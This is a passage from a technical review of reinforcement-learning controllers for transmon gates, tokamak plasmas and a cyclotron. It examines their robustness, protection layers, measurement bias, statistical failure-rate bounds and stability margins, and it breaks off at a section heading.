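Nguyen, Motzoi and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning pulses for transmon qubit entangling gates*, trained a policy to design two-qubit gates on a simulated pair of transmons, the type of superconducting qubit in the experiments above. They compared its pulses, which have 80 adjustable numbers, with the "direct" pulse, a standard design with six. One learned pulse matched the direct pulse, with 99.9% accuracy in 249 nanoseconds. Another reached 99.9% in 178 nanoseconds, but only one training run in a dozen produced such a pulse.

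In the first robustness test, the device's properties fluctuated at random every 0.22 nanoseconds. The learned pulses were more accurate than the direct one for fluctuations of up to 0.5%. Beyond that, the longer learned pulse behaved like the direct one, and the shorter one got worse faster.

Such rapid noise mostly averages out. The longer pulse spans 1,120 of these intervals, so independent 0.5% fluctuations shift a property's average over the pulse by only about 0.015%. A slow drift of 0.5% shifts the average by the full 0.5%, which is a much harsher test.

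Under drift, the learned pulses did worse by comparison. They were sensitive to changes in every property that Nguyen and colleagues tested, while the direct pulse was sensitive mainly to one. The likely reason is that the learned pulses drive the qubits hard, push part of the quantum state into higher energy levels and create unwanted interactions that cancel only at the end of the gate. That cancellation depends on all the device's properties having the expected values. A simpler pulse creates fewer effects that have to cancel.

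This seems to conflict with the pulses from Baum's team, which worked for weeks. Both results could be right if the IBM machines drifted only a little, or if training on real, slightly varying hardware favours more tolerant pulses. Baum and colleagues did not measure how far the relevant properties had drifted, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Nguyen and colleagues address drift by training the policy on many versions of the device and telling it how far each property has drifted. The policy can then design a new pulse for moderate drift without further training, and it needs less retraining than usual for larger drift. In the simulation, the policy receives the exact size of each change. On a real processor, someone would first have to measure it, which brings back part of the calibration work the method was supposed to save.

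Guatto, Susto and Ticozzi (2024), in *Improving robustness of quantum feedback control with reinforcement learning*, studied policies that repeatedly measure and correct a simulated three-level quantum system. They increased the noise and recorded how much each controller tolerated before the fidelity, a score for how closely the system matches its target state, fell below 0.9. The baseline was a basic controller that responds only to the latest measurement and was designed for perfect measurements.

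The learned policies did better than the basic controller when measurements gave the right answer 80% of the time. The basic controller coped with noise that drains energy from the system up to a level of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the learned policies coped up to 0.8 or 0.9. The policy that reached 0.9 had trained with noise. A policy that reached 0.8 had trained in a noise-free model, so its result is better evidence of tolerance to conditions outside training.

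The advantage shrank as the measurements became less accurate. The policies that also received an estimate of the quantum state then tolerated about as much noise as the basic controller, although in one example their performance declined more slowly as the noise increased. The policy that received only measurement results and its own previous actions never reached a fidelity of 0.9. Policies trained directly on a device usually have the same limited information, so a decline in readout quality after training could threaten them more than extra noise.

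## What protected the apparatus, and whose robustness did the runs test?

A lost plasma or a misdirected beam can damage equipment, unlike a failed qubit reset, so teams on tokamaks and accelerators combine a policy with conventional controllers, command limits and automatic stops. A successful run shows that the whole system worked, and how much of the success is due to the policy depends on what the other parts did.

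### The plasma that the policy receives

In all the live tokamak runs described so far, a conventional controller created the plasma. Degrave and colleagues handed control to the policy at a preset time, when the plasma still had a low elongation and was therefore easier to hold. The policy then stretched it into shapes that were harder to hold. For the rotation experiment on DIII-D, Sonker and colleagues copied the settings of an older shot known to be stable, and their policy started only after the plasma current had finished rising.

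This keeps an untried policy away from the delicate early phase. It also leaves untested how the policy would handle a plasma that is off-centre, too hot or already oscillating when the policy takes control.

Some teams also make the switch gradual. Wang and colleagues, whose neural network sets target coil currents on TCV, blended its targets with preprogrammed ones over 25 milliseconds in shot 87970. Five milliseconds in, the network's output had a weight of only 20%, which would have reduced the effect of a bad first command.

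The handover time also affects which plasmas a policy controls. Seo and colleagues compared shots from before and after the policy took part in their tearing-avoidance session. All but one of the earlier shots disrupted, compared with two of the later ones. But the earlier group includes shots in which a tear developed before the policy was due to start. Including them makes the policy look better, because it only received plasmas that had survived until the handover.

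### What happens when the window closes

Most policies then act for a limited time. In shot 20177 on EXL-50U, the policy had control for 200 milliseconds. Ten takeovers of that length would total two seconds of learned control. The DIII-D shape controllers ran at the end of other teams' shots, which also protected the research programme because those teams lost little data if the plasma was lost.

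The end of the window is harder to interpret. In shot 20177, the plasma moved far from mid-height after the conventional system took over again. Xing and colleagues exclude this motion from the window their claims cover, and they apply the same rule to their LQR controller. The rule is consistent, but the plasma had begun to drift under the policy, before the conventional controller took over. This makes it unclear which controller was at fault, as it is for the HL-3 disruptions that followed the return to PID.

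Scoring the first few tens of milliseconds after each return to PID, and comparing them with shots that PID controlled throughout, would help distinguish these explanations. It would also provide evidence about fallback control, because a fallback controller has to take over a plasma that the policy is losing.

### Limits on commands

The DIII-D shape policies send each coil a number between −10 and +10, which the choppers convert into a fraction of the available supply voltage. The network therefore cannot command more voltage than the supply can give. But a permitted voltage can still drive a coil's current too high if it lasts long enough, and EAST's protection system ended a shot for that reason.

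*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a common software framework for running learned models on the DIII-D tokamak. The framework's last stage sets minimum and maximum values for beam power, microwave power, gas-valve voltages, mirror angles and certain coil currents. Lower levels of the control system already enforce many of these limits, and the team repeated them as a precaution.

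Clipping limits commands to the permitted range, so a policy that commands twice the maximum beam power produces the same plasma as one that commands slightly too much. A record of commanded and delivered values would show the difference. Seo and colleagues provide some of this information by reporting that their most cautious policy often hit the minimum beam power. Subbotin and colleagues do not report how often their policies' commands reached the limits of the range.

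### Loops and checks that stay active

Other controllers often keep running alongside the policy. In the first DIII-D shape test, the control system added the fast height loop's commands to the policy's, so the team could not credit the plasma's steady height to either one alone until it switched the loop off in the next shot.

Seo and colleagues left much more to conventional control. Existing algorithms converted the policy's two targets into coil currents and the individual powers of eight beams. They also held the edge safety factor near 3 and the beam torque at or below 1 newton-metre. If the policy is not blamed for the loss of current control in shot 193282, it should not be credited with what these algorithms did in the successful shots.

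Rothstein and colleagues' framework also checks the data for unconverged reconstructions, temperatures at or below zero, and measurements that are too old before a model runs. If an essential input fails a check, the controller sends no command for that cycle. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same actuator, the framework blocks both and informs the operators.

These checks catch obvious faults, but a density reading that is 10% wrong would pass all three. Seo and colleagues calculated that an error of that size changes their tearability score by about 20% on average. Rothstein and colleagues also acknowledge that sending no command can be "more dangerous than a bad action", and suggest that future versions could shut the plasma down in a planned way instead.

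### Automatic stops

TCV has a supervisor that can change the whole plan during a shot. *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (Vu, Felici and colleagues, 2020) describes how it switches between normal, backup, shutdown and disruption-mitigation modes when it detects an abnormal event. Vu and colleagues tested it on plasmas pushed towards their density limit, a common route to disruption. Degrave and colleagues do not say whether a supervisor of this kind was active during their shots.

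Accelerators rely on a similar chain. *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* (Schmidt, 2016) divides protection at the Large Hadron Collider into three parts: monitors for the beam and the equipment, a means of stopping safely (such as steering the beam into a dump block), and interlocks that connect the two.

The two-stage interlock on the cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institut supplemented the institute's standard protection. Haj Tahar and colleagues set it to trip on high losses, invalid signals, or an extracted current more than 20% from its nominal value. When it restored the last valid settings, it added a small random change so that the policy would not repeat the same mistake. A policy that lost control did not regain it until the beam had been steady for at least 40 seconds.

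The overnight runs were free of interlocks, as the abstract of Haj Tahar's 2026 talk says, but the five training runs caused 88. In the 72-turn mode, the policy tripped an interlock about once every 30 steps before it converged and once every 140 steps afterwards. In the 74-turn mode, it tripped one about every 23 steps before and every 128 steps after. The policy was still trying random variations during training, which probably explains much of the difference between the training steps after convergence and the overnight runs.

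Operators also tripped interlocks, three, three, seven and zero times in their four mode changes, so an interlock is a normal event on this machine. These counts cannot be used to compare operators with the policy, because the operators were working at a much higher beam current. A night without interlocks is also limited evidence, since losses in the 74-turn mode rose for hours without reaching the threshold.

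All of these systems monitor the consequences of control, such as a lost beam or an abnormal plasma. The DIII-D framework also checks inputs and commands, but only for validity, range and conflict. None of them checks whether the policy's choice made sense for the machine's state.

One way to do so would be to compute the policy's reward during the run. Tracey and colleagues note that this does not happen on TCV. The reward there depends on the plasma's shape, which the team reconstructs after the shot. Codes fast enough to reconstruct it during a shot do exist, though, for both TCV and DIII-D. At the cyclotron, the reward uses only measured signals and settings, so the team could follow it all night.

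A stricter option is a control barrier function, a mathematical check that every command keeps the machine inside a defined safe set. Anzalone recommends this for accelerators but warns that the real machine may still leave the safe set when a learned model predicts the effect of a command.

### Who can stop a run, and what changes afterwards

People react too slowly to regain control of an elongated plasma by hand, so human judgement matters mostly before and between shots. At DIII-D, according to Rothstein and colleagues, engineers look after the hardware, while physics operators run experiments for the researchers and may tell them that a plasma cannot be achieved.

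Degrave, Subbotin, Seo, Sonker, Xing and their colleagues do not describe what operators watched while the policy had control, or who could end the shot early. Haj Tahar and colleagues left their policies running overnight but do not say who was on duty. The table shows what the papers report about stopping a run and changing the next one.

| Experiment | Means of ending the policy's control | Change reported after a problem |
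|---|---|---|
| TCV, Degrave and colleagues | Not described | Added a reward to keep two transformer coil currents similar |
| DIII-D shape, Subbotin and colleagues | Operators can switch between the policy and standard control; no automatic stop described | Trained new policies at constant pressure for the second session |
| DIII-D tearing, Seo and colleagues | Not described | Later shots used policies with looser tearability limits; no reason given |
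| DIII-D rotation, Sonker and colleagues | Not described | None |
| EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues | Return to conventional control at the end of the window | None; the policy stayed frozen |
| EAST shape control | Protection against excessive coil current | Rescaled and filtered one of the policy's inputs |
| Cyclotron, Haj Tahar and colleagues | Two-stage interlock | Narrowed the control ranges at high current |

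Seo and colleagues come closest to a full session log, with a chart of each shot's performance. Sonker and colleagues mention faults in the beams and the microwave sources during their session, but don't say whether these affected the one shot they present. The cyclotron's software recorded the time, type and cause of every interlock, but the paper gives only totals. Publishing the causes would help readers tell a policy's mistakes from instrument faults.

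Changing a controller after a bad run is good practice, but evidence about the new version then has to be gathered from scratch. The EAST shot that the protection system stopped and the later one that ran to completion tested different controllers, because the input was rescaled between them.

### Does a clean record belong to the policy?

There is a good case for judging the controller and its protection layers as one system. Nobody would run a power plant with a neural network and no interlocks, and conventional controllers also work behind limits and protection systems. An operator who intends to keep the same layers needs to know how the combination behaves. Containment also makes the first trials possible, because testing a policy on the machine means letting it make some mistakes there.

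Citing a policy's past record is a problem once someone moves the policy to another machine, removes a protective layer or extends the period in which the policy acts. The record covers only the phases in which the policy acted, with the layers that were in place at the time. For example, a policy that has run only on settled plasmas has no record in current ramps, however many clean shots it has.

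Checking which layers intervened partly separates the policy's robustness from that of its protection. If an interlock, clamp or input check never acted, it did not affect the outcome, so the result reflects the policy and the work of whoever prepared the plasma. If one did act, the run shows that the protection worked and gives one example of the policy needing it. A loop that is always active contributes throughout the run, and only a test with the loop switched off can show how much. Teams should therefore publish how often each layer intervened, even if it never did.

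By this measure, the 2022 TCV runs provide some of the most direct evidence about a policy. It commanded all 19 coils, and Degrave and colleagues describe no other feedback loop helping it after the handover. The evidence from the tearing-avoidance runs is less direct, because the policy chose two targets and relied on conventional control to reach them.

### When a stop is itself a failure

Some research machines can tolerate failures and learn from them. EXL-50U kept operating after a series of shots in which more than a third of its plasmas disrupted. Xing and colleagues also cite a survey of JET, a large European tokamak, where better operating methods cut the disruption rate from about 15% to below 4% over a decade. Seo and colleagues warn that even a few disruptions at ITER's scale could irreversibly damage the plasma-facing components. Schmidt makes a similar point about the Large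 Hadron Collider, where one accident could stop operation for years.

A fallback controller on such a machine must therefore work quickly and on the first attempt. The DIII-D framework aims for a cycle of 5 to 50 milliseconds. Even in 5 milliseconds, a displacement would grow about 1,100-fold at the highest growth rate seen on TCV, and Rothstein and colleagues consider the framework unsuitable for stopping a plasma's vertical escape. A fallback for vertical control would need to be part of the fast control loop and be ready to take over at every step. None of the live experiments described here deliberately handed a failing plasma from a policy to a fallback controller. A small tokamak could test such a handover at modest cost.

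Even a successful interlock could be a problem for the reactors that Transmutex wants to drive with cyclotrons, because the reactor's power depends directly on the beam. Haj Tahar and colleagues expect such plants to need interruptions that are orders of magnitude rarer and much shorter than existing accelerators tolerate, with faults compensated within a few seconds. Their safe mode waits for 40 seconds of steady beam before the policy can resume, and they acknowledge that they have not shown recovery from a major hardware failure at the speed a reactor would need.

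## How much can be inferred from the runs that were published?

If a policy controlled a plasma without help and the plasma survived, the implications for the next run depend on how accurately the team measured the result, which part of the run the published figure covers, and how many comparable runs there were.

### A shape calculated from magnetic signals

The published shape errors depend on equilibrium reconstruction, which infers the plasma's shape from magnetic sensors around the vessel. These sensors measure the combined field of the coils, the vessel and the plasma. The code starts with an assumed distribution of current inside the plasma, calculates the readings it would cause, and adjusts the distribution to minimize the squared differences from the real readings. The distribution must also satisfy the Grad–Shafranov equation. The plasma's outline is then the outermost magnetic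 surface that closes on itself.

Degrave and colleagues took the plasma's outline from LIUQE, the equilibrium reconstruction code used at TCV, and described it by 128 points. They measured the shortest distance from each of 32 target points to this outline. Their boundary error is the root mean square of these distances over time.

LIUQE's calculated plasma outline typically differs from camera images by about 1 cm, which is as large as the boundary errors it measured in the 2022 experiments. An error of 0.65 cm means that the calculated outline was 0.65 cm from its target, but the real one may have been about a centimetre further off. Differences between two similar shots are more reliable, because a bias that affects both cancels out.

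The LIUQE reconstruction is also not an independent check on the policy. LIUQE uses the same magnetic sensors as the policy and the same force-balance equation as the training simulator, and it supplied the plasma states from which the training episodes began.

Suppose the sensors give the plasma's height as z + b, where z is the true height and b is a constant calibration error. A perfect policy brings the measured height to zero, which puts the real plasma at −b. A reconstruction from the same sensors also gives a height of zero, so the published error is zero for any b. In practice, the reconstruction code fits dozens of sensors at once, so a single bad probe would be inconsistent with the others and worsen the fit. Teams could publish the quality of the fit next to the shape error so that readers can spot such faults, though this would not reveal an error common to all the sensors.

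Even the scale of a measurement can be in doubt. Xing and colleagues matched their EXL-50U simulator to recorded shots with factors of 2.3 and 2.6, which they describe as a correction for a mismatch between diagnostics and reconstruction. They do not establish which scale is right. If the model's is, the average errors reported as 1 to 5 mm in the live shots were actually about 0.4 to 2 mm. Their comparison with PID holds either way, because both controllers used the same height signal.

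On DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues took the target shape and starting states from EFIT reconstructions. Their simulator calculates a slightly different magnetic field for the same plasma. A policy that holds its target perfectly in the simulator could therefore show a small error when EFIT evaluates the shot, which would look like imprecise control.

Cameras offer a more independent check because they record light from the plasma and need no magnetic model. Degrave and colleagues publish camera images of a divertor plasma and of the two droplets. The droplet image is good evidence that two separate plasmas existed, but the team did not use the images to measure boundary errors. A second reconstruction code could expose a numerical mistake or a poor assumption about the current profile, but it would be a weaker check than a camera because it would use the same sensor readings.

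### Which part of the run counts

Degrave and colleagues report errors for several periods of their basic TCV sequence. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other three, because the mean squared error over a period is the average of the mean squared errors of its parts, weighted by their duration.

| Period | Current error (kA) | Boundary error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma resting against the limiter, 0.1–0.45 s | 0.71 | 0.78 |
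| Divertor shape, 0.55–0.8 s | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Whole scored period, 0.1–1.0 s | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Remaining 0.3 s (calculated) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

During the remaining 0.3 seconds, which include the shape changes and the current reduction, the boundary error was about 60% larger than in the divertor phase. Reporting only the divertor phase would therefore have understated the error for the run as a whole. The error over the whole scored period is the fairest single figure, although scoring starts 13 milliseconds after the handover.

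Subbotin and colleagues computed their error distributions from the last 100 milliseconds of eleven shots. That is 1.1 seconds of plasma in total, a little over a third of the time the policy had control in their longest single run. This includes about 4,400 control cycles, but neighbouring cycles are nearly identical, so even a smooth histogram of them represents only eleven shots.

On EXL-50U, the scored window starts at the handover, so the time-weighted tracking score gives almost no weight to a disturbance at that point. The average error counts it in full, so it is the better measure of a handover disturbance.

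Teams also choose which shots to show. Xing and colleagues call their seven shots "representative" and list them as 20150, 20151, 20173, 20174, 20175, 20177 and 20179. The list includes every shot from 20173 to 20179 except 20176 and 20178. A table of every shot in which the policy was due to take over, with the outcome and the reason for any exclusion, would explain the gaps and take very little effort to produce.

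### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes a clean record unlikely, so a clean record counts against high rates. By convention, one rules out every value of p that would produce the clean record less than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05, or p > 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

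If a controller completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of failure per run, p, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, uses the same relationship to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe.

| Successful runs, no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
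| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For low rates, the number of runs needed is about 3 divided by the rate.

The seven scored shots on EXL-50U therefore rule out failure rates above 35%. If the policy took over ten times and succeeded each time, that limit falls to 26%. These are upper limits, and the policy may fail very rarely, but the record is not enough to distinguish a very good policy from a mediocre one. A policy that loses one plasma in three would still get through seven runs without a loss about 6% of the time.

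The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Xing and colleagues describe all the takeovers as stable, including shot 20177, in which the plasma drifted and its oscillations grew as the current fell. Counting that shot as a failure would give one failure in ten and raise the bound from 26% to 39%. Unpublished failures have a larger effect. If seven published successes came from ten attempts, three of which failed, the correct bound would be 61% instead of 35%.

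The unit of the failure rate also matters. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say the rate should be per hour for systems that control something continuously and per demand for systems that act only when called upon. A plasma controller is closer to the first kind. If each of ten takeovers lasted 200 milliseconds, as in shot 20177, the policy had control for two seconds in total. Assuming a constant failure rate, the 95% upper bound is 3 divided by the total time, or 1.5 failures per second. The record therefore does not rule out a policy that would lose the plasma every 0.7 seconds on average. Longer runs would improve this bound faster than more short ones, since each shot takes machine time to prepare.

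### Why 26% is not better than 38%

A bound of 26% for a policy does not show that it is safer than conventional control, which had a 38% disruption rate on EXL-50U, because the two figures measure different things. The 38% comes from whole discharges, including the rise and fall of the plasma current, and includes disruptions unrelated to vertical control. Loss of vertical control ended about 73 of the 251 plasmas, or 29%.

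The policy ran only for short windows, and only on plasmas that had already survived for more than half a second under PID. The 251 shots were also taken about 4,400 shot numbers earlier, in experiments with different heating and fuel.

As a rough calculation, suppose a discharge lasts one second and a disruption is equally likely at any moment. A 38% loss rate per discharge then corresponds to about 9% in any 200-millisecond window, and PID would have nearly a 40% chance of getting through ten such windows without a disruption. If disruptions are rarer while the current is steady, as seems likely, that chance would be higher. The proper baseline is the fraction of PID plasmas healthy at 550 milliseconds that lost control within the next 200.

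Showing an improvement on the 38% disruption rate would not take many runs. If the policy controlled seven comparable discharges and none disrupted, a 38% rate would be hard to believe, because at that rate all seven would avoid disruption only 3.5% of the time. But the policy would have to control each discharge from start to finish, including the current ramp, where it struggled.

### Shots from the same session

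The bound assumes that the runs are independent. Shots from one session share a machine set-up, sensor calibrations and usually a target, so if one succeeds, the others are more likely to succeed. On DIII-D, the wiring between coils and power supplies usually stays the same for a whole experimental day. The shot numbers on EXL-50U suggest that the seven scored shots came from only one or two sessions.

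Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list reasons why software runs depend on one another. Inputs that trigger a fault tend to arrive in clusters, a first failure can corrupt the program's internal state, and the operating environment can become steadily more demanding. All three have parallels on a tokamak.

Even a little dependence can weaken the bound considerably. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that something fixed for the day, such as a calibration, decides every outcome, so that all of that day's shots succeed or all fail. The chance of n successes is then

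0.2(1 − p) + 0.8(1 − p)ⁿ

For seven shots, the bound rises from 35% to 75%. Shots on other days would lower it, but a hundred more on the same day would hardly change it, because the first term does not shrink as n grows. The ARES accelerator team spread 22 trials over nine days, which is better in this respect.

Salako and Zhao also find that, in some circumstances, a system that has never failed deserves less confidence than one that has failed a few times. This is probably because isolated failures are evidence that outcomes vary from run to run, while strong dependence between runs would also produce an unbroken series of successes. In other cases, they find that assuming independence does no harm, so the assumption should be checked rather than dismissed.

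### A retrained policy starts a new count

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that a bad repair can make a program worse without limit. They think only a long run without failure can give confidence in a repaired program. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires that test evidence come from the same version of the software.

This applies with more force to neural networks, because retraining can change every weight, while a fix to a conventional controller may change only a few lines. The 2022 TCV work used one policy for each task, and most of these policies have a single published shot. One shot leaves the upper bound on the failure rate at 95%, which is almost no information about reliability. The policy for the ITER-like shape has two shots, one heated and one not, so its bound is 78%. On DIII-D, the evidence is divided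 among four policies.

One could instead count policies and ask how reliably the training method produces a good one. Littlewood and Strigini show that after n successes in n attempts, someone who started with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Six successful TCV policies would give 7/8. But the formula requires a count of every attempt, including TCV's less successful early shots, and no such count has been published.

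*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) treats a thoroughly retrained system as having a new, unknown failure rate that is related to the old one. If engineers can justify some confidence that the new version is no worse, part of the old version's record still counts. Testing both versions on the same simulated cases could support that confidence. This is harder to apply to the continuously learning system on Google's quantum processor, because it has no fixed version to test. There it makes more sense to count runs of the whole learning procedure.

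### Thousands of simulated runs

Simulated runs avoid most of these problems. A program can draw new conditions at random for each run, which makes the runs independent, and it can record every outcome. Large numbers of runs are also practical. The TCV team could have completed 2,995 one-second tests of a finished policy in about five hours with the 5,000 copies of the simulator it used for training.

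If 10,000 simulated runs produce no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, but that bound applies only to the simulator, under the conditions the program samples. CERN's phase-correcting agent completed 50 simulated episodes without a failure, which gives a bound of 5.8%, yet it was unreliable on the real accelerator.

To turn a simulated bound into one for the machine, engineers need to know how often the two disagree about whether a run fails. The real failure rate is at most the simulated rate plus the rate of disagreement. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same cautious rule for any modelling assumption, which is to assume that the system fails whenever the assumption is wrong. Engineers can estimate the rate of disagreement only from live runs. If simulator and machine agreed in ten out of ten, they could still disagree in up to 26% of runs, and adding the 0.03% bound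 from ten thousand simulations brings the total to 26.03%.

Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for ruling them out. A failure in the simulator gives engineers a specific case to examine and perhaps repeat carefully on the machine.

### How far the classic limits apply

Engineers have known for decades that counting successful runs cannot prove very high reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Seeing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini show that, if nothing else is known about a system, running for some time without failure gives it an even chance of running for as long again. Showing a median life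 of a billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free testing. Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match human drivers, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night.

Present tokamaks have no such targets. A research machine that can tolerate one loss in a hundred needs 299 clean shots, about a month of operation at TCV's 2024 rate. The conventional EXL-50U controller already has a useful record because it runs in every shot. EXL-50U recorded 95 disruptions, close to the 96 or so failures that Kalra and Paddock calculate are needed to know a failure rate to within 20% of its value. A learned policy could build up a comparable record if it ran in ordinary operation. But a power plant that could accept one loss in a thousand pulses would need 2,995 clean pulses, which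 would take most of a year at TCV's rate, with no retraining in between.

One way to learn more from fewer runs is to count a more common event, as Bishop (2016) suggests in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*. Crashes are much more frequent than deaths, and will remain so because seat belts and air bags will still prevent most crashes from being fatal, so about a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. The tokamak equivalent would be to count large vertical excursions instead of disruptions. The substitute has to be something that leads to the failure. Average tracking error would be a poor choice, since the TCV snowflake shot with the smaller X-point error was the one that disrupted.

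Butler and Finelli show that accelerated testing saves time only if a system receives inputs rarely and each test is quick. With a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years. A tokamak policy receives thousands of inputs a second, and nobody can make a real plasma evolve faster. Having the policy take over several times within one shot would produce more handovers to score, but they would not be independent because they would share a plasma. Qubit resets have no such problem, because the experiment can repeat them thousands of times a second.

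Each run can also provide more evidence if it is made harder than normal operation. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this works for software, which usually has no measurable source of stress and can fail abruptly on an unusual combination of inputs. Stress tests suit plasma control better, since pressure and the growth rate of the vertical instability are both measurable stresses, and the errors of the first DIII-D policies rose with pressure. But a plasma can also change abruptly, as in the TCV snowflake, when its boundary jumps from one X-point to another. Stress tests are therefore most convincing when they also cover the conditions under which such jumps occur.

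The most developed reply combines test runs with prior evidence. Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody would put a car on the road without other reasons to trust it, and their method takes these into account without requiring a complete description of the engineer's beliefs. The engineer states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some ambitious value ε. The method then finds the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. After n clean runs, the confidence that the failure rate is at most p (where p is larger than ε) is at least

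θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This confidence is a degree of belief about the policy, whereas the 95% in the earlier bound is how often the test would detect a bad policy. The table applies the formula to a policy with a required failure rate of 1% and an ambitious rate of 0.1%.

| Confidence before the live runs | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
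| 90% | 83 |

Strong prior evidence considerably reduces the number of test runs an engineer needs, but with weak evidence the engineer may need more runs than the simple bound requires. Ten clean runs add very little in any case, raising a prior confidence of 80% to just over 81%.

Almost all the confidence then comes from whatever justified the 80%. Littlewood and Strigini insist that such beliefs need a scientific foundation. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, one of Zhao's co-authors concedes that strong claims "remain hard to prove" and that the result depends heavily on the initial confidence. Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case and may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard.

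Zhao and colleagues suggest two sources for the prior confidence. One is a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as an interlock that does not use a neural network. The claim would then cover the policy and the interlock together. The other is the fraction of earlier systems passing similar checks that turned out to be as reliable as hoped. For learned controllers, calculating that fraction would require a record of how every policy that passed its simulated tests performed on the machine, including the ones that failed.

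## Can these tests stand in for a stability margin?

Engineers judge a conventional controller partly by counting successful runs, but they also calculate its stability margin, the amount of error the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. None of the tokamak, accelerator or quantum papers described so far reports a margin for its learned policy, so their tests would have to show how much error the loop can tolerate.

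### One loop, worked through

Take a plasma whose height z grows at γ = 1,400 per second, the rate Degrave and colleagues reached on TCV. The controller pushes back in proportion to the height it measured a short time τ ago:

dz/dt = γ·z(t) − g·z(t − τ)

The gain g sets how hard the controller pushes. Assume a delay τ of 0.2 milliseconds, which is two control cycles on TCV.

If g is below 1,400 per second, the push is weaker than the instability and the plasma escapes. If g is too large, the controller reacts too strongly to old information. It keeps pushing after the plasma has passed mid-height, and each swing is larger than the last. At the boundary between these swings and a stable loop, the swings neither grow nor shrink, and their angular frequency ω satisfies

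tan(ωτ) = ω/γ, with g = √(γ² + ω²)

Here the plasma would oscillate about 1,090 times a second, and g is about 6,990 per second, or 5 times the minimum. The loop is stable for every gain between 1,400 and 6,990 per second, and for no others. Because the stable gains form a single interval, knowing its two ends is enough to know that every gain between them is stable.

The upper limit comes entirely from the delay. *Classical Stability Margins by PID Control* (2023) shows that an unstable plant of this simple kind has no upper gain limit without a delay. The equation for ω has a solution only if the growth rate multiplied by the delay is below 1. When that product reaches 1, the interval closes and no proportional gain works.

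| Growth rate (per second) | Growth rate × delay of 0.2 ms | Stable gains, as multiples of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.024 | 1 to 65 |
| 400 | 0.08 | 1 to 19 |
| 1,400 | 0.28 | 1 to 5 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 4,000 | 0.8 | 1 to 1.4 |
| 5,000 | 1 | none |

The first two rows are the upper ends of sample ranges for the NSTX-U and DIII-D tokamaks in *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (2026). The tutorial also says that a delay of 0.1 milliseconds perceptibly affects vertical control on NSTX-U. The same delay would hardly matter in the simple loop, which suggests that other lags in the real machine already use up much of the allowance. *Implications of Vertical Stability Control on the SPARC Tokamak* (2024) assumes a filter lag of 0.2 milliseconds and a further delay of 0.3 milliseconds. If both acted as pure delay on the plasma with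 a growth rate of 1,400 per second, the stable gains would run only from 1 to about 1.65 times the minimum.

If an engineer sets g to 3,150 per second, 2.25 times the minimum, the loop can tolerate a gain error of up to a factor of about 2.2 in either direction, which is its gain margin, or a rise in delay from 0.20 to 0.39 milliseconds. Engineers usually express the delay allowance as a phase margin, the share of one oscillation that the extra delay takes up, here 31 degrees out of 360. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) gives a factor of two in gain and 45 degrees of phase as typical requirements. This loop meets the gain requirement but not the phase requirement, and no choice of g would raise its phase margin above about 32 degrees.

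### What a neural network changes

The Xing team's basic policy for EXL-50U reads only the plasma's height and returns a voltage, so it is a proportional controller whose gain can vary with the height. The TCV policy reads about 90 measurements and commands 19 coils, so its gain is a matrix of more than 1,700 numbers that can change with the measurements.

Such a policy might hold the plasma at growth rates of 300 and 500 per second and still fail at 400, where it receives different readings and its response need not lie between the other two. It probably does work at 400, because trained networks usually respond smoothly, but the two tests don't prove it. With a fixed gain of 3,150 per second, by contrast, one calculation shows that the loop in the example is stable at every growth rate below 3,150. More complicated linear loops can have several separate ranges of stable gains, but *Stability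 of PID-Controlled Linear Time-Delay Feedback Systems* (Martelli, 2008) gives procedures that find all the boundaries in a finite number of steps.

Point tests are more informative when their results form a trend with a known cause, as in the DIII-D heating scan and the stepped noise tests by Guatto and colleagues. A smooth trend makes an unexpected result between two test points less likely, but it cannot rule out an abrupt change.

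### A high average with a failing corner

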